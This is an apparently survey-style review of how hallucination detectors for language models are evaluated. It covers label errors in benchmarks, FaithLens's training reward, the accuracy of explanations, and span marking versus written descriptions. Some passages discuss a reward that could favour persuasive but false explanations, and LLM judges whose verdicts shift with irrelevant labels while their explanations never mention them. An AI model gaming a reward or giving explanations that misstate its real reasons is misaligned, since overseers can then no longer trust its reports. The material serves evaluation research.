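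### Wrong and disputed labels

All of these scores depend on the labels being correct. When Kovács and colleagues reviewed their code test set, a language model flagged possible problems and the team made the final decisions. They moved 235 span boundaries and deleted 23 spans even though a program had recorded the position of every edit, so human labels need at least as much checking.

Seo and colleagues looked for bad labels in 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks for verifiers. Four language models judged every item. If at least one disagreed with the human label, the team used three further prompts to check that model's reasoning. Two of the researchers then examined each of the 344 items that passed this filter.

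| Finding | Items | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The label is wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The label is right and the model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

Many of the ambiguous items depend on what the reader knows. In one, the source calls a football club "United" and the claim calls it the "Red Devils". Readers who know that this is a nickname for Manchester United would accept the claim, but others might not. Other items depend on precision, such as whether a source that gives 1000.3 supports a claim of 1000. The "few" in the clinic text would belong with the 30% that Seo and colleagues attribute to vague or ambiguous language.

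Older datasets can have more label errors. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) sampled 160 items from each of four older datasets. Where a group of language models disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers relabelled the item without seeing the original label or the models' answer.

| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong |
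|---|---|---|
| News summaries (from Maynez and colleagues) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| Dialogue (BEGIN) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| Fact verification (VitaminC) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

In one dialogue item, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the generated text is "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label, "inconsistent", was wrong, but the models were often wrong too. When the models and labels disagreed, the researchers agreed with the models in 62% of cases on BEGIN and only 28% on PAWS.

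The news summaries matter for SHAM-Bench, because almost a third of its examples are summaries adapted from the same collection. Huang and Lane did not check the labels they inherited, but they did examine what GPT-5-mini missed. Of 10,066 spans marked by annotators, 7,542 overlapped with something it had flagged. GPT-5.4 then sorted the other 2,524 by the likely reason for the miss:

- labelling error: 64%
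- overgeneralisation, where the response stretches what the source supports: 14%
- unsupported detail: 11%
- misattribution, where the response assigns a fact to the wrong person or passage: 7%
- subjective language: 3%

If that is right, about 16% of all the marked spans are labelling errors. That figure is uncertain because no person checked GPT-5.4's verdicts. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini come from the same company and may well make the same mistakes, in which case one would fail to catch the other's. The category is also broad, since it includes modest inferences, which a strict annotator could reasonably mark, and fragments of errors that GPT-5-mini had flagged with different boundaries.

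Annotators also overlook errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a revised version of RAGTruth that differs from the original in 1,546 cases. In 676 of them, the original annotators had marked nothing and the revision adds at least one span. In one example, the source reports that an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the response gives "100 passengers and 5 crew". A detector that caught this mistake would have lost precision under the original labels.

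### How relabelling changes the rankings

The two relabelling studies give reason to doubt that the rankings on SHAM-Bench hold up despite its bad labels. Huang and Lane expect them to, roughly because random mistakes in the labels would lower every detector's score by a similar amount and mostly preserve the order. The table shows the detectors with the most notable results in each study. Both studies ranked nine detectors. Seo and colleagues report macro-F1, and Nahum and colleagues report AUROC.

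| Study | Detector | Original labels | Corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1st, unchanged |
| | MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2nd to 5th |
| | o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3rd to 2nd |
| Nahum and colleagues | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3rd to 1st |
| | Entailment model, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1st to 2nd |
| | DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.84 | 0.80 | 2nd to 8th |

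In both studies, general language models gained more than the trained detectors. One likely reason is that a detector trained on a dataset also learns its annotators' habits, including their mistakes, and is scored as correct for repeating them. Nahum and colleagues found some support for this when they reversed or removed training labels that contradicted the language models' confident predictions. The fine-tuned models then improved by up to 4% on the corrected test.

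However, the way both teams searched for errors also favoured general models. Suppose 100 labels are wrong, and the language models disagree with 60 of them but make the same mistake as the annotators on the other 40. The researchers correct only the 60. The language models' answers are now marked right on those 60, but their wrong answers on the other 40 are still marked right too. Seo and colleagues reduced this bias by leaving the four models used in the search out of their ranking, but other general models tend to make similar mistakes. To find out how much of the reversal is real, researchers would also need to relabel a random sample of the items on which the models and the annotators agreed.

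The ambiguous items show how strong this selection can be. Scored against the items' original labels, o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4 and MiniCheck 30.9, while random guessing would give around 50. Items entered this group only if at least one general model had disagreed with the label, so similar models were almost certain to score low. MiniCheck's apparent advantage on these items had helped put it in second place.

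#### When a model writes the labels

Some benchmarks avoid the cost of human labels by using a judge model's verdicts. To measure how this affects detectors' scores, Chen and colleagues relabelled the TRIVIA+ test set with a language model, whose labels were right 74.9% of the time, and scored the same detectors against both sets of labels.

| Detector | F1 against human labels | F1 against the model's labels |
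|---|---|---|
| Judge with three worked examples | 0.692 | 0.929 |
| Judge with an optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.675 | 0.763 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.708 |

All four detectors score within 0.03 of each other against the human labels. Against the model's labels, the judges appear far better than the rest, because they resemble the model that produced those labels and make the same mistakes. Random label errors lower the scores instead. When the team flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the F1 of the judge given three examples fell to 0.613.

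GPT-4o-mini assigned every label in *OpenHalDet* and could compare each response with a reference answer. This comparison makes labeling fairly easy for short questions, but summaries are harder because a faithful summary can differ completely from the reference. None of the 16 detectors had an AUROC above 0.70 on summaries from any of the four main generators, and label errors may explain some of these low scores.

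## Detectors that explain their verdicts

Most trained verifiers return a probability, and encoders mark words, but neither gives a reason. A detector that generates text can add an *explanation*, a written statement of what is wrong and why, which gives the user something specific to check against the source. However, the explanation also comes from a language model, so it can contain errors.

### Four properties of an explanation

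An explanation can have any of these properties without having the others:

- **It reads well.** The writing is clear and the argument is easy to follow.
- **It names the real error.** The words or facts it objects to are the ones that are wrong.
- **It reflects how the detector reached its verdict.** The reason it gives is the one that determined the verdict. Researchers call such an explanation "faithful", which is a different sense from faithfulness to a source.
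- **It helps someone.** A person or a program does a task better with it than without it.

Suppose a detector correctly judges the clinic text to be unsupported and gives this explanation:

> According to the text, the clinic treated its patients in March. In the source, twelve patients were readmitted in March and their treatment is undated, so the source does not support this claim.

The explanation reads well and the verdict is right, but the reason is wrong. The source does date the treatment to March, and the explanation doesn't mention the actual errors, "241" and "Leeds". An editor who followed it would delete "in March" and leave both errors in.

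A detector's explanation can name real errors without reflecting how the detector reached its verdict. For example, a detector might flag a short text about a hospital and explain, "The source gives 214 patients, not 241, and does not mention Leeds." Both errors may be real, but if the detector flags nearly every short text about hospitals, it would have flagged a correct version too.

An explanation can also support a verdict without being true. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, gave language models short lists of statements such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", then asked who hangs out with a student. They checked whether each explanation implied the model's answer and whether it was consistent with the statements. The table gives results for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model.

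| Order of writing | Explanation implies the answer | Explanation is true to the statements |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, then explanation | 95% | 52% |
| Explanation, then answer | 65% | 73% |

Current models are far better at such puzzles, but the pattern is still a reason for caution. When the answer came first, the explanation nearly always supported it, whether or not the statements did. In 90% of those cases, a right answer came with a true explanation or a wrong answer came with a false one. A user who finds that an explanation misreports the source should therefore distrust the verdict as well.

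### How FaithLens learns to explain

FaithLens, which matched GPT-5.2's accuracy in the comparison of verifiers, writes out its reasoning, then an explanation for the user, then a one-word verdict. The data available for training verifiers had labels but no explanations. Si and colleagues therefore had a stronger model write some, filtered them, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the rest:

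1. DeepSeek-V3.2 receives a document and a claim from the FactCG training data. It writes its reasoning, an explanation and a label.
2. A program discards the example if DeepSeek's label differs from the one in the dataset. This removed 14,258 of 35,554 examples.
3. The Llama model, not yet trained for the task, processes the document, the claim and DeepSeek's reasoning, and the program records the probability it gives the correct label. The program repeats this with the explanation added and keeps the example only if the probability rises. This removed 4,363 more.
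4. To keep the data varied, the program sorts examples into ten clusters by topic and wording and takes the most central example of each as a probe. It then shows Llama the candidate as a worked example before each probe. The candidate stays if it makes the correct label more probable on at least five of the ten. This removed another 5,004.
5. The team fine-tunes Llama on the remaining 11,929 examples.
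6. Reinforcement learning follows, on 16,714 harder examples. The model writes seven outputs for each one, and training makes the outputs with above-average rewards more probable.

The label filter matters because an explanation attached to a wrong label supports the wrong verdict. The filter also removes many difficult examples, which is one reason the team added the diversity filter.

The reward in the last step is a sum of three parts, each either 0 or 1:

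> *R* = *R*_pred + *R*_exp + *R*_format

- *R*_pred is 1 if the verdict is correct.
- *R*_exp is 1 if a weaker model, given the document, the claim and the explanation, returns the correct label.
- *R*_format is 1 if the output has the required layout.

The weaker model is the original Llama, which had a macro-F1 of only 56.3 on the twelve test tasks. Si and colleagues reason that if an explanation leads a model this weak to the right label, it must convey the relevant evidence clearly.

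#### Persuasion and accuracy

The reward does not check that claim directly. The four invented outputs below all have the required layout. They are for the clinic text, where the correct verdict is "unsupported".

| Explanation | Verdict | Weaker model's label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source gives 214 patients, not 241, and does not mention Leeds | Unsupported | Unsupported | 3 |
| The source gives March only as the month of the readmissions | Unsupported | Unsupported | 3 |
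| Some of the details differ | Unsupported | Supported | 2 |
| The source confirms the number of patients | Supported | Supported | 1 |

The false explanation about March gets the same reward as the accurate one, because the reward depends on the label the weaker model returns, not on the reason. The reward can therefore favour persuasion over accuracy. This effect is limited, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict gets no reward. The weaker model is also given the document, so naming the real error is probably often the surest way to get the correct label from it.

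A weaker model could, however, copy the verdict from the explanation without following the argument, in which case *R*_exp would mostly duplicate *R*_pred. Both of the FaithLens explanations that the paper prints include the verdict as well as the reason. In one, the verdict is that "the claim is not fully substantiated". Deleting such sentences before giving the explanation to the weaker model would remove this shortcut.

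Si and colleagues also tried other models in the weaker model's role. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the average quality rating of the finished detector's explanations fell from 90.4 to 86.5. They suggest that a strong model can ignore a faulty explanation and still find the right label, so faulty explanations are rewarded too. A weak model depends more on the explanation, which makes its label a better test of whether the explanation had any effect, but also makes the model easier to mislead. With Qwen2.5-7B, another weak model, the rating was 88.4, so part of the benefit may come from suiting the explanations to one model.

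### A simpler recipe

In *HuDEx*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model of the same size without reinforcement learning. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, wrote explanations and labels for two datasets, and a third already had explanations. The team kept the 93.7% of examples whose new label matched the original, had people check a sample of the explanations, and fine-tuned the small model on the resulting data. Like FaithLens, HuDEx filters examples by label, but it doesn't automatically test whether an explanation is useful to a reader.

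GPT-4o then rated the explanations for clarity and for factuality, which covers whether they contain hallucinations or contradictions. Each score is out of 3.

| Dataset | Clarity: HuDEx | Clarity: Llama 3 70B | Factuality: HuDEx | Factuality: Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval dialogues | 2.41 | 2.30 | 2.12 | 1.93 |
| HaluEval answers | 2.52 | 2.15 | 2.30 | 2.42 |
| FaithDial dialogues | 2.42 | 2.45 | 2.22 | 2.59 |

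On two of the three datasets, HuDEx's explanations were clearer than those of the model that wrote its training explanations, and on two they were less factual. On HaluEval's answers they were both clearer and less factual. A small model may learn a larger one's writing style more easily than its accuracy, and a combined score would hide this. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HuDEx relies on its own knowledge when the source is inadequate, and that its explanations can then contain hallucinations.

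### How models and people rated FaithLens

For FaithLens, Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score explanations from 1 to 5 for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, and converted the scores to percentages.

| Detector | Readability | Helpfulness | Informativeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 86.1 | 94.4 |
| FaithLens | 92.4 | 93.4 | 85.4 | 90.4 |
| FaithLens trained without *R*_exp | 88.5 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 84.7 |
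| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 84.8 | 73.0 | 84.1 |
| ClearCheck | 85.2 | 79.0 | 67.8 | 77.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 75.3 | 72.3 | 68.2 | 71.9 |

GPT-4.1 rated only the explanations of correct verdicts. This leaves out the cases where a fluent explanation could do the most harm, such as a false alarm that persuades an editor to change a correct sentence. It also means the detectors' ratings come from partly different items.

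These scores measure how readable and helpful GPT-4.1 found each explanation. The instructions stated that the verdict was correct and did not ask GPT-4.1 to check whether the explanation named the real error. It had the document and could have given wrong reasons lower scores, but we can't tell from the ratings whether it did. The instructions also define informativeness to include detail beyond what the verdict needs. In one example from the paper, a claim mentions two American laws, but the document discusses only one. FaithLens, GPT-4o and o1 all identify the missing law. FaithLens also restates the claim and lists other laws that the document mentions. Si and colleagues count this extra detail as an advantage, though a user in a hurry might prefer o1's two-sentence explanation.

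A second judge, GPT-5-mini, also gave FaithLens 90.4 but lowered GPT-5.2's score to 92.0. Under the new judge, the readability score for GPT-4.1's own explanations fell by 4.5 points. Si and colleagues take this as a sign that models favour their own writing. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's readability score fell by 5.0 points, so GPT-5-mini may just score readability more strictly.

People compared FaithLens with GPT-4o on 120 items, ten from each task. Three students judged each pair, and the majority decided.

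| Criterion | FaithLens better | Tie | GPT-4o better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Helpfulness | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Readability | 15% | 63% | 23% |

The students confirmed that FaithLens's explanations contain more information and look more helpful than those of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They used the same three criteria as GPT-4.1, so their votes are no better than its judgments as evidence that the explanations identify the real errors. They also did not use the explanations for a task, so their votes on helpfulness are only opinions about how useful the explanations would be.

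The reward used in training comes closer to measuring whether an explanation helps, because the weaker model has to use the explanation to choose a label. But a label is of little use to someone who has to correct the text. Removing this reward, *R*_exp, lowered GPT-4.1's average rating of the explanations from 90.4 to 84.7, with the largest fall in helpfulness, and lowered macro-F1 by only 0.7 points. None of these tests examined whether an explanation reflects how FaithLens reached its verdict.

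### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Checking whether an explanation names the real error requires knowing where the error is. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) used news summaries in which a program had changed a date, name, number or pronoun, or negated a sentence. Annotators labelled more than 3,600 explanations from sixteen models, all for summaries that the models had correctly called inconsistent.

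In one of these summaries, the only error was the pronoun "he" for the television cook Mary Berry. GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 both identified it, but Claude's explanation also objected to a statement about Berry's loyalty to the BBC that the article supports. Alpaca-13B, a small model, falsely claimed that the article never mentioned Berry's departure from the show.

Only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Google's Bard gave correct explanations more than half the time, and nine of the sixteen models gave them less than 10% of the time. A model's accuracy in classifying summaries was a poor guide to the quality of its explanations. GPT-3.5-turbo classified summaries more accurately than Claude 1.3 but gave only about half as many correct explanations. Laban and colleagues argue that giving no explanation may be better than giving a plausible but wrong one.

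Explanations can also reveal errors that human annotators missed. On another dataset, GPT-4 flagged 101 summaries that the original annotators had labelled consistent, and its explanations identified a real error in 80 of them. An annotator can check a specific objection much faster than they can search a whole document for errors.

#### Scoring the verdict and the reason together

In *SummExecEdit*, Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) made the errors harder to spot. A language model replaced one phrase in an accurate summary and recorded the error it had introduced. They removed edits that simply changed a date or number or swapped in an antonym, which left 2,121 inconsistent summaries. GPT-4o gave each of the detector's explanations 1 point if it was entirely correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 otherwise. The joint score is the average over all the inconsistent summaries, with 0 for those the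 detector missed.

| Detector | Share of errors detected | Explanation score when detected | Joint score | Explanation score when told there is an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

Llama 3.1 8B detected the most errors of these four, but mainly because it flagged nearly everything, including about 80% of the error-free summaries. Its low explanation score shows that it was guessing, which recall alone would not show. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged far fewer summaries, but usually for a good reason. All four models did much better on the whole set when told that the summary contained an error, so many of their failures came from not noticing the error. None of these models is current, so the joint scores are a poor guide to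 what the best models can do now.

Thorat and colleagues sorted 350 faulty explanations by what was wrong with them:

- 45.4% blamed an unrelated part of the summary or document, like the explanation about March in the clinic example.
- 28.9% named the real error but added irrelevant objections.
- 15.4% complained about missing details instead of false ones.
- 10.3% were vague or incomplete.

The study also measured how well a judge model can grade explanations. GPT-4o's grades correlated at 0.60 with human grades when it was given the document, the altered summary and the explanation. The correlation rose to 0.83 when it instead compared the explanation with the recorded description of the error. Without that description, a judge has to find the error itself before it can tell whether the explanation is right. GPT-4.1 had no reference explanations when it rated FaithLens, which is another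 reason not to treat those ratings as evidence of accuracy.

#### Finding the wrong step in a chain of reasoning

*C2-Faith* provides more recent evidence from mathematics. The researchers took 450 solutions in which people had marked every step correct, and used a language model to replace one middle step in each with a plausible but illogical one. Each judge received the whole solution and had to return the number of the faulty step or report that there was none.

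| Judge | Noticed an error | Named the exact step | Flagged an intact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

When o4-mini flagged a corrupted solution, it named the right step 72% of the time and came within two steps 79% of the time. When it named the wrong step, it tended to pick one before the error, probably because it stopped at the first step that looked suspicious. It also flagged some intact solutions, which suggests that some of the 94.2% of corrupted solutions it flagged were flagged because of a sound step, though a test that counted only verdicts would score them as successes.

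The judges were better at telling corrupted steps from intact ones when they assessed a single given step in light of the steps before it. In this setting, o4-mini flagged 92.0% of the corrupted steps and 10.4% of the intact ones. But false alarms add up over a whole solution, as they do over a long list of claims. At this rate, o4-mini would flag at least one step in about 76% of flawless solutions of 13 steps, the median length.

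Naming the faulty step is easier than explaining what is wrong with it, so o4-mini's 68.0% is probably an upper limit on how often it could have explained the inserted errors correctly. The figure may not apply to summaries, where the detector compares text with a source instead of following an argument. All three judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Whether the explanation reflects the detector's process

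Researchers cannot simply look up why a language model reached a verdict, so they test its explanation indirectly. They change something that should not affect the verdict and check whether it does. If it does and the explanation omits the change, the explanation has left out part of the cause.

In one test from *The Judge Who Never Admits*, researchers used the prompt to date one of two answers to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped the dates. On factual questions, the swap changed the rate at which GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, yet none of its explanations mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its explanations, but its rate still changed by 32 points, so mentioning the dates did not make its verdicts less biased. *The Silent Judge* (2025) used similar labels and found that explanations never acknowledged them.

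Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, turned the idea into a formal standard for judges that compare summaries. Let *X* be the texts, *C* an irrelevant label attached to them, *r* the verdict and *e* the explanation. The judge passes if

> Pr(*r* | *X*, *C*) = Pr(*r* | *X*) and E[*φ*(*e*) | *X*, *C*] = E[*φ*(*e*) | *X*]

where *φ* is any measurable feature of the explanation, such as how closely its wording matches the label. In plain words, neither the verdicts nor the typical content of the explanations should depend on the label.

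Each pair had one summary from a language model and one from older software that copies sentences from the source. The judge compared the two summaries without labels, with true labels, with the labels swapped, and with an impressive but meaningless badge. In a fifth condition, it received the swapped labels and then the true ones.

The most revealing cases are those in which the verdict stays the same but the explanation changes. Suppose a judge with no labels rejects a summary of the clinic's record because it gives 241 patients instead of 214. Told that older software wrote the summary, it rejects it again, but now because the style is "mechanical". At least one of these explanations is likely to be a justification composed to suit the circumstances. To measure such changes, Tapwal and colleagues convert both explanations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compute

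> *δ* = (1 − cos(*e*₁, *e*₂)) ÷ 2

where cos is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Identical explanations therefore score 0. A model's wording also varies from run to run, so *δ* is only meaningful in comparison with the difference between two runs without labels.

The team found that labels and badges substantially influenced both verdicts and explanations. Their best remedy was to make the judge write notes on each summary, citing passages from the source, before it stated any preference. The judge could not edit these notes and had to base its scores on them alone. This ties the verdict more closely to the stated evidence, but a label could still influence which passages the judge cites.

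These studies cover judges that choose between two texts, and a detector that compares one text with a source may behave differently. Passing such a test is also limited evidence, because it rules out only the influences the researchers tested.

FaithLens writes its verdict after the explanation, so the explanation can influence it. But the verdict seems to depend mostly on the reasoning that comes before the explanation. Before reinforcement learning, a version trained to write only reasoning and a verdict had a macro-F1 of 81.2. A version with only an explanation and a verdict reached 75.8, and the version with all three reached 82.6. The explanation may therefore be closer to a readable report for the user than to the basis of the verdict.

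A more direct test would be to change the fact that the explanation cites. If a detector flags "The clinic treated 241 patients in March" because "the source gives 214", changing the source to 241 should reverse the verdict. Lei and colleagues ran a similar test on supported claims by deleting a necessary sentence from the source. Even FactCG often kept its verdict, which gives some reason to expect that some explanations would fail the more direct test. FactCG writes no explanations, but if it had cited the deleted sentence as its reason, the explanation would often have described the document correctly but misstated why the detector reached its verdict.

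## Written explanations compared with marked words

Since a written explanation can be wrong in several ways, a user might prefer a detector that only marks the faulty words. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, recommend the opposite. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some errors do not correspond to any single span.
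2. When an error does, the boundaries of the span are often arbitrary.
3. A marked span does not show what is wrong with the words.
4. A short written description of each error avoids these problems, so detectors should describe errors instead of marking them.

A description here is an explanation that covers exactly one error. In the source text of their main example, police investigate Philips, which has sold over 250,000 units on Amazon, and then let it continue operating. In the summary, police investigate Amazon after record sales and order it to stop operating. They argue that lists of claims don't solve the problem either. If a detector rejects the claim that the police ordered Amazon to stop operating, the user can't tell whether the company, the police or the order is wrong.

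The clinic's record gives some simple cases on which to test the argument. The last two texts in the table are new.

| Generated text | Words an annotator could mark | Description |
|---|---|---|
| "treated 241 patients" | "241" | The source gives 214 patients |
| "The clinic, in Leeds" | "Leeds" or "in Leeds" | The source does not give the clinic's location |
| "The clinic treated 214 patients in March." | None | The text leaves out the twelve readmissions |
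| "The clinic treated twelve patients and readmitted 214." | "twelve" and "214", or "treated" and "readmitted" | The text swaps the two numbers |

### Errors that fit no single span

The last text in the table is the hardest for a detector that marks words. The source supports every word in it, and only the pairing of numbers with verbs is wrong. Swapping either the numbers or the verbs would fix the sentence, so one annotator could mark the numbers and another the verbs. The F1 between their markings would then be 0, even though both understood the error.

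Real generators make similar mistakes. In an example from *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024), a summary places a paraglider's fall in the valley where the rescue team had been training. The source mentions both, but the fall happened about 30 miles away. The paper checks the summary using question-answer pairs, which are more structured than free text. A program generates the pairs from the summary, and each pair covers one relation between a verb or event noun and one of its participants or circumstances. The pair "Where did someone fall? In the Annalong Valley" fails, while the pairs about who fell can pass. For the clinic text with the swapped numbers, "Who treated someone? The clinic" would pass and "Who did someone treat? Twelve patients" would fail.

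In Cattan and colleagues' data, 27% of the verbs and event nouns had some relations that the source supported and some that it did not, so a single verdict on the whole claim would have hidden the difference. Peisakhovsky and colleagues object that one question-answer pair can contain several facts. For example, the answer "Following Amazon's record number of sales" could be wrong about the company, the record or the order of events. The method also depends on the program that writes the pairs, which had an F1 of about 76 for verbs and 72 for nouns.

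Some errors extend over a whole statement. In *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had three language models mark the words that were wrong in 40 hallucinated answers from a medical dataset. The models largely agreed, with an average F1 of 0.87 between pairs of markings, but a human expert who checked 18 of the spans accepted only one fully and another partly. Most of the answers had reversed the source's conclusion. For example, one denied that a certain part of an implant affects alignment and credited a different part instead. Marking the entire sentence would be no more informative than a verdict on it, but a written explanation could state that the conclusion is reversed. With only one expert and 18 spans, this evidence shows that such errors exist but not how common they are.

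Omissions leave nothing to mark in the generated text. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) studied translation annotation schemes that let an annotator mark the omitted words in the source or record an error with the position "missing". In the clinic example, the annotator could mark "Twelve were readmitted" in the source. People don't apply these options consistently. The F1 between two annotators' omission marks was 0.36 on one dataset and 0.20 on another.

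A written description can easily express an omission. However, Peisakhovsky and colleagues count only information present in the summary as an error, so they score a description of an omission as a false alarm.

### Arbitrary boundaries

In the phrase "a record number of sales", the source supports the sales but not the record. Peisakhovsky and colleagues point out that an annotator could reasonably mark "record", "record number" or the whole phrase.

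A written rule can settle many such cases, but different teams choose opposite rules. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked for the longest continuous span, covering the whole fact. Peisakhovsky and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to search for errors, asked it to describe each error and give the shortest unsupported span. In the clinic text, the first rule could give "treated 241 patients in March" and the second "241". The word F1 between those two markings is 0.33, although they identify the same error. Huang and Lane found this kind of difference in SHAM-Bench, where GPT-5-mini's spans were on average 23 words longer than the reference when it found an error but marked too much.

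People can differ greatly in what they mark. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), which concerns descriptions of images, reports that 80% to 86% of the characters labelled as hallucinated were marked by only one of three annotators. Annotators disagree partly about boundaries, such as whether to include correct details attached to a wrongly identified object, and partly about whether a statement is wrong at all.

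In a translation study, Almaghout and colleagues compared people's error markings with each other and with those of four language models. They used two scores. One counts two spans as matching if they share a single character, so it almost ignores boundaries. The other counts the characters that the spans share, so it depends more on boundaries. WMT is an annual translation competition. The third dataset consists of web pages in 70 language pairs.

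| Dataset | Any overlap: two people | Any overlap: model and person | Characters: two people | Characters: model and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2023 | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.43 | 0.27–0.39 |
| WMT 2025 | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.43 | 0.16–0.18 |
| Web pages | 0.36 | 0.23–0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.25 |

Even when any overlap counted as a match, two people had an F1 of only 0.36 to 0.51. They mostly disagreed about which passages contain an error rather than where it begins and ends, and written descriptions would not remove that disagreement. Boundaries seem to matter more when one annotator is a model. On the 2025 data, agreement between models and people fell from about 0.31 to 0.17 when measured by character, while agreement between people hardly changed. Part of this gap probably comes from the Egyptian Arabic translations. About 60% of them were in the wrong variety of Arabic, and people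 marked these in full while the models mostly overlooked the error.

These results are indirect evidence about hallucinations, because translation errors include small matters of style, and people agree less about those than about serious errors. Almaghout and colleagues also turned off reasoning for two of the three open-weight models and set it to low for the third, so the models could probably have done better.

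### What is wrong with the marked words

Peisakhovsky and colleagues discuss a summary that says a company was "ordered by the police to cease operations", although in the source the police let it continue. They note that a reader who sees the phrase highlighted might think that someone other than the police gave the order.

How much a written explanation adds to marked words depends on the error and the length of the source. A reader who sees "241" highlighted will suspect the number and can find "214" within seconds in a two-sentence record, but would have to search for it in a 50-page report. The explanation "The source gives 214 patients" provides the correct number, which the reader can check with a quick search. An explanation adds less when the error is an unsupported detail such as "in Leeds", because no single passage can confirm that the source never mentions it. The reader still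 has to trust the detector or read the whole document.

A description can also explain that readers may disagree about a word like "few", whereas a highlight suggests that the word is wrong.

This part of the argument is the most convincing, but it assumes that the description is accurate.

### The case for marked words

A span has an exact position, so a program can highlight it, delete it or send it to another model. A description has to be linked back to the text first. Language models are bad at giving positions as numbers. In the translation study, at least 80% of the spans at the models' stated positions did not match the words the models quoted. Almaghout and colleagues searched for the quoted words and used the first match, which can fail when a word occurs twice, like "in" in the clinic text. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*,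 found that the most consistent method was to have the model copy out the text with tags around each span. Numerical positions were competitive only when the researchers had numbered the input. Encoders such as LettuceDetect don't have this problem with locating spans.

Spans are also easy to score. A few lines of code can compare two sets of marked characters, and the result is the same every time. Two written explanations of the same error may have hardly any words in common, so scoring them requires a person or a second model, whose mistakes affect the result.

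When the exact position of an error is known, researchers can also test whether a detector locates it more often than chance. For *MedHal-Loc*, Chen, Lu and colleagues had a language model insert a single error into each of 300 medical statements and recorded its position. They then checked whether the part of the text that each detector scored as most suspicious overlapped the error. They compared this with picking a part of the same kind at random, because a whole sentence is more likely than a short phrase to contain the error by chance. FAVA marks spans without ranking them, so its row gives the share of statements in which any marked span overlapped the error.

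| Detector | Overlaps the error | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, by clause | 62.0% | 41.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT, by sentence | 81.4% | 68.7% |
| FAVA, by span | 55.3% | about 18.8% |
| Pipeline that extracts subject–relation–object triples | 39.3% | 36.0% |

The triples pipeline, the team's own earlier detector, was barely better than chance at finding the error, mainly because its triples covered only 59% of the errors. Developers often promote such systems as explainable because they attach each verdict to a specific fact. The pipeline's F1 for detecting whether an answer contained a hallucination was 0.609, the second best of five detectors, so a developer who looked only at that score would not have noticed how poorly it located errors. The two results come from partly different data, since the detection score averages five medical datasets.

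### How FINAL scores descriptions

To test detectors that write descriptions, Peisakhovsky and colleagues built a benchmark called FINAL. They started from DeFacto, a dataset in which people had explained what was wrong with summaries, and did all the annotation themselves:

1. Select 1,150 summaries that DeFacto labels inconsistent and 500 that it labels consistent.
2. Turn each explanation into a list of descriptions, one for each error. About a quarter of the explanations needed no change and half only had to be split up. The rest were vague, incomplete or wrong in some other way. Discard summaries that are almost entirely invented.
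3. Have GPT-4o list as many further errors as it can find, and check each suggestion by hand.
4. Discard the 181 summaries with suggestions that the annotators could not settle. In one, the summary called an accident "serious" and the source said only that the injured needed hospital treatment.

The third step raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131, an increase of 31%. It also revealed errors in 128 of the 500 summaries labelled consistent. Two annotators who independently reviewed GPT-4o's suggestions for 150 summaries agreed on 88% of them, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.73. This is higher than most agreement scores for spans, but judging a written suggestion is easier than finding an error unaided.

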